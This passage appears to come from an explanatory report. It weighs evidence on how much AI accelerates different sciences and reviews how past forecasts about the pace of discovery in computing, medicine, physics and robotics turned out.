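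The life sciences rank last by the share of cases in which AI both performed better and used less computing than the method it replaced. But that share depends heavily on what AI replaced. Common statistical methods, such as logistic regression, often run in seconds, so a neural network rarely uses less computing. A detailed fluid simulation can occupy a supercomputer for days, so a neural network almost always uses less. Across all fields, AI was better on both counts in 13.9% of the cases where it replaced a statistical method, and in 41.1% of those where it replaced scientific computing, which mostly means simulation.

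In the life sciences, the older method was nearly always statistical. In physical modelling, about 45% of the older methods were scientific computing. Suppose AI did equally well in every field against the same kind of method. The expected share for physical modelling would be:

(0.55 × 13.9%) + (0.45 × 41.1%) ≈ 26%

The same calculation gives roughly 15% for the life sciences, so the older methods alone would produce a gap of about 11 percentage points between the two fields. The actual gap is about 14. The older methods don't explain everything, because even when compared only with statistical methods, AI was both better and cheaper in just 6.2% of life-science cases, less than half the average for all fields.

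Computing time also matters less in much of biology. In one of the comparisons, a neural network predicted patients' disease risk from a health survey with 95% accuracy, against 85% for the older method, but it took at least ten times as long to run. That would matter little to a hospital if it meant waiting a minute instead of a few seconds.

Ignoring cost changes the order of the fields. AI performed better than older methods, or in a few cases equally well, in 73% of comparisons in the life sciences, 69% in Earth and space science, and 53% in both physical modelling and engineering. After Manso, Fu and Thompson again adjusted for the different older methods, the life sciences came out about as expected, Earth and space science 8 points above, physical modelling 9 points below, and engineering 17 points below.

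This is the best support for the common forecast in any of these studies, since it puts biology ahead of robotics and most of physics, but it is still weak. The engineering figure comes from 59 cases, only some of which involve robots. Physical modelling includes chemistry and materials science, while astronomy, which many people would count as physics, is in the group that did best. Many of the life-science comparisons concern medicine, where a more accurate prediction of who will fall ill is useful but is not a discovery about how the illness works.

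The comparisons are also getting old. AI was both better and cheaper than scientific computing in 30.5% of cases from 2016 to 2019, and in 49.5% from 2020 to 2024. Its results against statistical methods barely changed. If both trends have continued, AI has since gained more ground in fields that depend on simulation, including much of physics.

Manso, Fu and Thompson deliberately left out AI that does a researcher's own work. Even if their data ran to the end of 2026, it would not include Claude's nine-loop calculation, GPT-5's protein recipes or the search for new enzyme systems. The study therefore does not cover most of what Amodei and the economists disagree about.

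Reducing the computation a science needs may not speed up its progress. When neural networks replaced scientific computing, they reduced the computation needed about 600-fold on average. In one case, a network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times as fast as the standard method, though its average error was 22%, compared with 18% for the standard method. Astronomers can now respond to a signal sooner, including by pointing a telescope at its source, but they still have to wait for the next pair of black holes to collide.

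### Output and topics in 41 million papers

The largest of these studies is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, James Evans and colleagues, 2024). A language model picked out the papers that used AI from 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

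Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The difference in the number of papers does not mean that AI made research three times faster.

The study can identify AI users only by their papers, so prolific scientists are more likely to count as users even if AI did not increase their output. If 1 paper in 100 uses AI, a scientist with 50 papers has about a 40% chance of having used it at least once, while a scientist with 5 has about a 5% chance.

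The papers go back to 1980, so the AI in many of them is machine learning from before ChatGPT. For example, a scientist who trained a small neural network to sort cell images in 2012 counts as an AI user.

Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics that scientists study. They converted each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than an equal number of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another.

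The narrowing appeared in all six fields, so it gives no reason to expect AI to speed up biology more or less than physics. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists toward questions with plenty of data. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues offers some support, because nearly half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. But most also said AI gave them better access to ideas from other fields. The narrowing is also small, at under 5%, and could easily disappear as AI gets better at working with little data, or grow as more scientists use AI.

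Fengli Xu, one of the study's leaders, sometimes informally asks audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research, and few people raise their hands. When he asks whether a junior PhD student would help, 80% to 90% do, according to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*. Biology's reputation as the field that gains most from AI comes in large part from AlphaFold. If general assistants turn out to matter more, biology loses some of that advantage, because physicists and engineers can use them too.

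### A randomised trial with social scientists

Experimenters can avoid the problem with prolific scientists by choosing at random who gets AI. Anthropic did this in social science, a field outside the usual comparison, for *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). It recruited social scientists who had not yet used coding agents, gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more projects that involved data than the control group, but did not submit or post more papers.

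The same researchers also followed about 250 social scientists who had already chosen to use coding agents. As in the *Nature* study, these users did produce more research than non-users. The trial therefore suggests that at least some of the threefold difference in papers is due to differences in who chooses to use AI.

The study could have missed an effect of AI on finished work, because six months is a short time to start, finish and write up a project. The two groups also differed less in their use of AI than intended, since many people in the control group used it anyway. For data analysis, 42% of those given Claude Code used AI, compared with 35% of the control group. A 14% rise in new projects is quite large for such a small difference in use.

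Nobody has published a comparable trial covering biology, physics and robotics. A well-known 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a student at MIT, reported that scientists at a large company had discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI. MIT later reviewed the paper and said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Some forecasts written before May 2025 use that figure, which is not reliable evidence.

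### Why nobody has measured an acceleration factor

Hours saved and computing costs measure what goes into research. Paper counts measure output, which Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to treat as progress. Calculating an acceleration factor requires a measure of findings or their uses, with a long record from before AI.

Hurricane forecasting has a record of its progress before AI, which makes it possible to estimate that AI sped up progress there by a factor of roughly 5. Most of biology has no similar record. Robotics has plenty of success rates, but most of its benchmarks are only a few years old and show little about the pace of progress before AI.

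The average of all measurable speedup factors would probably overstate how much science as a whole has sped up, because problems with a good measure of progress are likely to show unusually large speedups. One of Hassabis's conditions for a problem that suits AI is a clear number to improve, which also makes progress easy to measure. Such a number exists for protein structure and weather forecasting, but not for working out why a disease starts.

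The comparison also depends on how much weight each part of a field gets. Suppose AI speeds up half of biology by a factor of 10 and the other half by 1.2, for an average of 5.6, and speeds up some of physics by a factor of 20 and the rest by 1.1. Physics then averages 4.9, behind biology, if the fast part makes up 20% of the field, but 6.8, ahead of biology, if it makes up 30%. These shares depend on how much each kind of progress matters, and a particle physicist and a weather forecaster could reasonably give very different answers.

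Early measurements are also likely to make AI's effect look larger in fields with short projects. The biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues examined took six years on average. If AI gives a biologist a better idea in 2026 and makes the project twice as fast, the result still won't appear until 2029, whereas a mathematician may have a proof the same afternoon. Biology could therefore look slow in every study published so far even if it eventually gains more from AI than any other science.

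The best way to settle the question would be to give advanced AI to randomly chosen laboratories in several fields and count the findings that other laboratories confirm over about five years. The trial would need a control group that works without AI, which is becoming harder to find. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

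## How past predictions about the pace of discovery turned out

A randomised trial across several fields would take years, but past predictions already provide evidence. People have predicted the pace of science for more than a century, and many of the dates they gave have passed. If earlier forecasters could tell which fields would move fast, the common forecast about biology, physics and robotics deserves more trust.

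### The RAND survey of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) collected predictions from 82 experts about when future breakthroughs would happen. About half of the experts were staff or consultants at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They answered questionnaires separately, saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answered again. Gordon and Helmer hoped that this procedure, the Delphi method, would keep persuasive people from swaying the group. Each panel's forecast for an event was the median of the years by which its members thought the event had a 50% chance of happening.

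Some of the biology forecasts look very accurate. The science panel expected that by 2000 it would be possible to correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes. In April 2000, French doctors reported that gene therapy had given two infants working immune systems. The panel also expected drugs that change personality to be widely used by 1983, about five years before Prozac reached American pharmacies. Its first two answers, however, were 2050 and 2000, and Gordon and Helmer reworded the question along the way, so the accuracy of the final answer may be partly luck. The panel was wrong to expect a general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 at the latest, since none exists yet.

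The panel did badly on computing. It expected automatic language translators by about 1975, 30 or 40 years before they were good enough for everyday use. Its space forecasts were worse. According to Time's *The Futurists*, the participants agreed that people would have a permanent base on the Moon long before 2000 and would have landed on Mars. Using this survey to predict which field would advance fastest would probably have led to the wrong choice, space travel.

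### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each item from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). A 3 meant that the innovation had not happened yet but still might. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

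Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts were judged successful. The rate was about 80% in computers and communication, and no higher than about 50% in any other field. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite television. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

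Kahn and Wiener did not foresee this difference between fields. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, and Muehlhauser argues that they must have thought each item more than 83% likely. That confidence was about right for computing but far too high for everything else, including health.

Some of the gap could be luck. The nine fields averaged only 11 items each. If each field had exactly 11, and every item had the same 45% chance of being right, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one field would get nine or more right. But Albright gives a plausible reason for computing's success. By 1967 computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

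The economist Kay (1998) wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of progress in materials, transport and pharmacology would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. This is compatible with Albright's scores, because a forecast such as "businesses will use computers everywhere" counts as a hit even if the computers turned out thousands of times more powerful than the forecaster imagined.

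### What counts as a hit

Accuracy rates depend heavily on who scores the predictions. The futurist blog Hinesight reports that its author and colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for himself. Albright's outside judges rated Kahn and Wiener's predictions 45% accurate.

Whether partial successes count as correct matters even more. About every five years, the Japanese government surveys experts on how technology will develop over the next 30 years. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, checked the first five surveys about 20 years after each. The share of forecasts that had fully come true fell from 28% for the first survey, in 1970, to 10% for the fifth, in 1991. With partial successes included, the share was 64% for the first survey and 68% for the fifth.

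Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of forecasts affected their accuracy. The area of technology was one of the nine, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

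This seems to contradict Albright, but the computing forecasts made in 1967 may have done well because forecasters had numbers to extrapolate. A study of accuracy can also miss whether forecasts were too early or too late. If medical forecasts typically predicted advances five years too early and computing forecasts predicted them five years too late, the two fields would look equally accurate.

Forecasters seem to find it harder to predict a technology's effects than the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions it checked had come true or were on their way. Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about technologies, and specialists predicted developments in their own subjects no better than other people did.

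### Predictions in physics and medicine

In 1894, Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize for precise optical measurements, said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles of their field. He expected future discoveries to come from measurements precise to the sixth decimal place. Physicists discovered X-rays the next year, radioactivity in 1896 and the electron in 1897, and quantum theory began in 1900. Michelson was partly right about precision, since small discrepancies in careful measurements helped persuade physicists to accept both quantum theory and relativity.

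In *The End of Science* (1996), the journalist John Horgan argued that scientists had already made their greatest discoveries. Two years later astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which nobody has yet explained. Horgan can reply that most discoveries since 1996, such as the Higgs boson, filled in theories that already existed. His claim is hard to disprove because people disagree about which discoveries count as great. He made a more precise prediction in 2002, when he bet the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces, and he won the bet.

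In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to achieve a controlled release of fusion energy within two decades. No fusion plant yet supplies a power grid. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. In 2006 the planners of ITER, an international test reactor in France, expected to switch it on in 2016. They now expect research to start in 2034.

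Lack of funding explains part of the delay in fusion. A 1976 US government plan gave different dates for different budgets, and its lowest budget would never have led to a working reactor. Spending later fell below even that level. Forecasts that depend on a budget can fail even when the scientists are right about the science.

Many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to find the "superpartners" predicted by supersymmetry, which are heavier relatives of the known particles. Physicists in Copenhagen started a bet on this in 2000 and later set a deadline of June 2016. The LHC had found no superpartners by then, so those who bet on a discovery lost, and it still has not found any. This failure has little to do with the speed of research, because the particles may not exist or may be too heavy for the LHC to make. Cleverer physicists could not have changed that, though they might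 have been more doubtful about the prediction.

When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years and the first treatments perhaps five years after that.

Diagnosis came later than predicted. In 2010, researchers who had followed about 19,000 women found that a score based on 101 genetic variants did not help predict heart disease. Treatments came closer to their predicted date. In 2015, the FDA approved two cholesterol drugs that block the protein made by PCSK9, a gene that researchers had linked to cholesterol in 2003. Clinton's claim can't be judged right or wrong because he gave no date, but medicine is still far from achieving what he described.

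The cost of reading a genome was much easier to predict. In 2004, when sequencing one cost more than $10 million, the US genome institute began funding work towards a $1,000 genome. In January 2014, Illumina announced machines that could reach that price. Genomics forecasters therefore predicted this measurable cost well, but they did badly at predicting what cheap genomes would do for patients.

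### Extending a measured trend

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested in 2016 how well such trends can be extended. They took cost records for 53 technologies, pretended to stand at each past date, and forecast later costs from earlier ones. They treated cost as falling at a steady percentage rate with random ups and downs. In the simplest version of their model:

typical error ≈ σ × √(h + h²/m)

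Here h is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of past data, and σ is the size of the yearly ups and downs. The first term under the root grows because the yearly ups and downs accumulate. The second grows faster because an error in the estimated trend throws the forecast further off every year.

If σ is 10% and there are ten years of data, a forecast for 20 years ahead would typically be off by a factor of about 2.2. Over those 20 years, a technology whose cost falls by 25% a year becomes about 300 times cheaper, while one whose cost falls by 3% a year becomes less than twice as cheap. An error of a factor of 2.2 is far too small for a forecaster to mistake one for the other.

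Technologies improve at very different rates. In 2021 Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee used patents to estimate how fast 1,757 areas of technology were improving. Their estimates ranged from about 2% to more than 200% a year. More than 80% of the areas improved by less than 25% a year, and the fastest were mostly in software and networks.

So forecasters can tell fast technologies from slow ones when they have a measured trend to follow. But anyone who extends the old trend is assuming that AI won't change the pace, which means an acceleration factor of 1. A good record of predicting how fast technologies improve is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict which of those rates AI will change.

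Predicting a discovery from a trend is harder than predicting a cost. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Gregory Laughlin scored known planets outside the solar system by how close their mass and temperature were to Earth's. The best scores had been rising for years, and Arbesman and Laughlin extended the trend to predict that astronomers would announce the first Earth-like planet in the first half of 2011, most likely in early May.

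Within weeks of the prediction, another team announced a candidate, Gliese 581g, but later analyses suggested that it does not exist. Kepler-186f, the first Earth-sized planet found at a distance from its star where water could be liquid, was announced in April 2014, but nobody has measured its mass. Proxima b, whose mass is at least 1.3 times Earth's, was announced in August 2016. The prediction was therefore off by about three to five years, depending on which planet counts. That is a good result for a discovery people had imagined for centuries, though astronomers had the advantage of new telescopes already in use.

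### Falling research productivity

A steady trend can hide a growing effort. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors showed this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by dividing the growth rate in each area by the number of researchers working on it:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ research effort

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity in chips therefore halved about every ten years. For new drugs it halved about every 20 years, a decline similar to the one Eroom's law describes. Crop yields grew no faster even though research effort rose between threefold and more than twentyfold, depending on the crop and the measure.

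Computing did worse than medicine by this measure, even though it advanced much faster. Chip companies kept up the pace by hiring more people. The measure treats equal percentage gains as equal progress, and critics can object that the latest doubling added as many transistors to a chip as all earlier progress combined.

These rates matter for a forecast like Amodei's. If productivity falls because researchers use up the easier ideas, and not simply because time passes, a field that makes a century of progress in a decade would also go through a century's decline in productivity. For new drugs, that means five halvings, or a 32-fold fall. To keep moving at ten times the old pace, drug research would need about 320 times its original effort by the end of the decade. Chip research would go through ten halvings and need about 10,000 times the effort.

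AI could supply that much extra thinking more easily than that many extra laboratories or trials, so the calculation favours medicine over chips less than the two numbers suggest.

### AI forecasts since 2021

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and, to a greater degree, superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems.

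A group of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, did better with forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They underestimated scores on a cybersecurity test, and they forecast $16 billion in revenue for AI companies, which reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

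The forecasters also underestimated AI in biology. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, mainly because models could now help people with little training in biology.

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI did this in 2026, though Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

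Todd says he should have paid more attention to proportions, since a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. For scores close to 100%, the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) are a better measure. Measured from the FrontierMath score of 2% when the 2025 survey opened, the odds of a right answer rose about 34-fold during the year. Another year like that would take the score to 96% by the end of 2026, very near what happened. But the forecast depends on the starting score. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score to 24% just before 2025 began, and the same method gives only 60% when it starts from there.

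According to Todd, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while AI experts, superforecasters and the public were too cautious. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. His scores almost all concern software, mathematics and business, so they show little about whether people misjudge laboratory science in the same way.

### Epoch AI's expectations for 2030

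Epoch AI compared fields in *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report for Google DeepMind that extended trends in computing power and test scores. The table shows some of the report's predictions alongside what has happened so far.

| Expectation | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027 | It scored 94% in September 2026 |
| AI may prove substantial theorems by itself before 2030 | It proved hundreds of open results in 2026 |
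| AI will answer open-ended questions about biology protocols by 2030 | Three years still to go |
| AI assistants will raise desk productivity by at least 10 to 20% | Scientists report savings worth about 12 to 16% |
| AI will probably not contribute to drugs approved by 2030 | No approved drug discovered by AI |

Epoch AI thought mathematics was particularly likely to benefit from AI, though it said it was unclear when AI would produce proofs independently. It was more cautious about drug development, noting that AI had designed proteins to bind to a chosen target only in demonstrations. Within a year, Claude had designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets, so desk work in biology has also moved quickly.

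The drug forecast could still prove wrong if the FDA approves zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill that Nimbus found partly with machine learning. Epoch AI worded the forecast more carefully in its summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, expecting that few if any drugs approved by 2030 would have benefited from the AI tools of 2025. Approval of zasocitinib would not contradict this version, because Nimbus identified the drug in 2020.

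Epoch AI also expected the physical parts of research to advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030, which fits events so far. But that is a difference between desk work and laboratory work, and it gives no reason to put biology ahead of physics or robotics.

### Too low for computing and too high for medicine?

It is easy to find exceptions to the pattern suggested by Kay's essay, the genome promises and Todd's scores, in which people expect too little from computing and too much from medicine.

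| Field | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years (it took until 1997) | 2024: AI will solve a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 (2026) |
| Medicine | 1970: the US Congress calls for the conquest of cancer by 1976 | 2020: many experts doubt that a COVID-19 vaccine can be ready in 12 to 18 months (11 months) |
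| Physics | 1955: controlled fusion within two decades | 1933: Ernest Rutherford calls power from atoms "moonshine" (first reactor in 1942) |
| Robotics | 2016: Lyft's president expects driverless cars to provide most of its rides within five years | 2004: two economists find it hard to imagine software that can turn left across traffic (Google had such cars by 2010) |

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who made the chess prediction, also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. They were decades too optimistic. By 2024, forecasts about AI in mathematics had become too pessimistic, by nearly three decades.

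Larger samples also give mixed results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their predictions "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the website Metaculus underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In medicine, one review listed in *Sample records for technological forecasting* compared 20 early predictions about new health technologies with later forecasts, rather than with what happened, and found only 5 inaccurate.

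Forecasters can seem to have underestimated progress in a fast field and overestimated it in a slow one just because of when their forecasts are scored, even if they had no bias about either. Suppose people in 2020 made equally uncertain forecasts about two fields, and one of the fields then moved fast. In 2026, a forecast that something would happen in 2040 can be shown to be too pessimistic only if it has already happened, which is much more likely in the fast field. In the slow field, the only visible misses are forecasts whose dates passed without the predicted event.

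Evidence of a persistent bias would be errors in the same direction over several decades, across a full list of forecasts rather than a selection of memorable ones. Kahn and Wiener's list is the best evidence of this kind, and it supports half of the pattern, because they expected too much in most fields outside computing, including transport, materials and health. Japan's surveys could provide a better test, because experts in many fields answer the same questions every few years. 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes rechecking the forecasts of the 1990s so that researchers can compare fields and learn why some forecasts failed.
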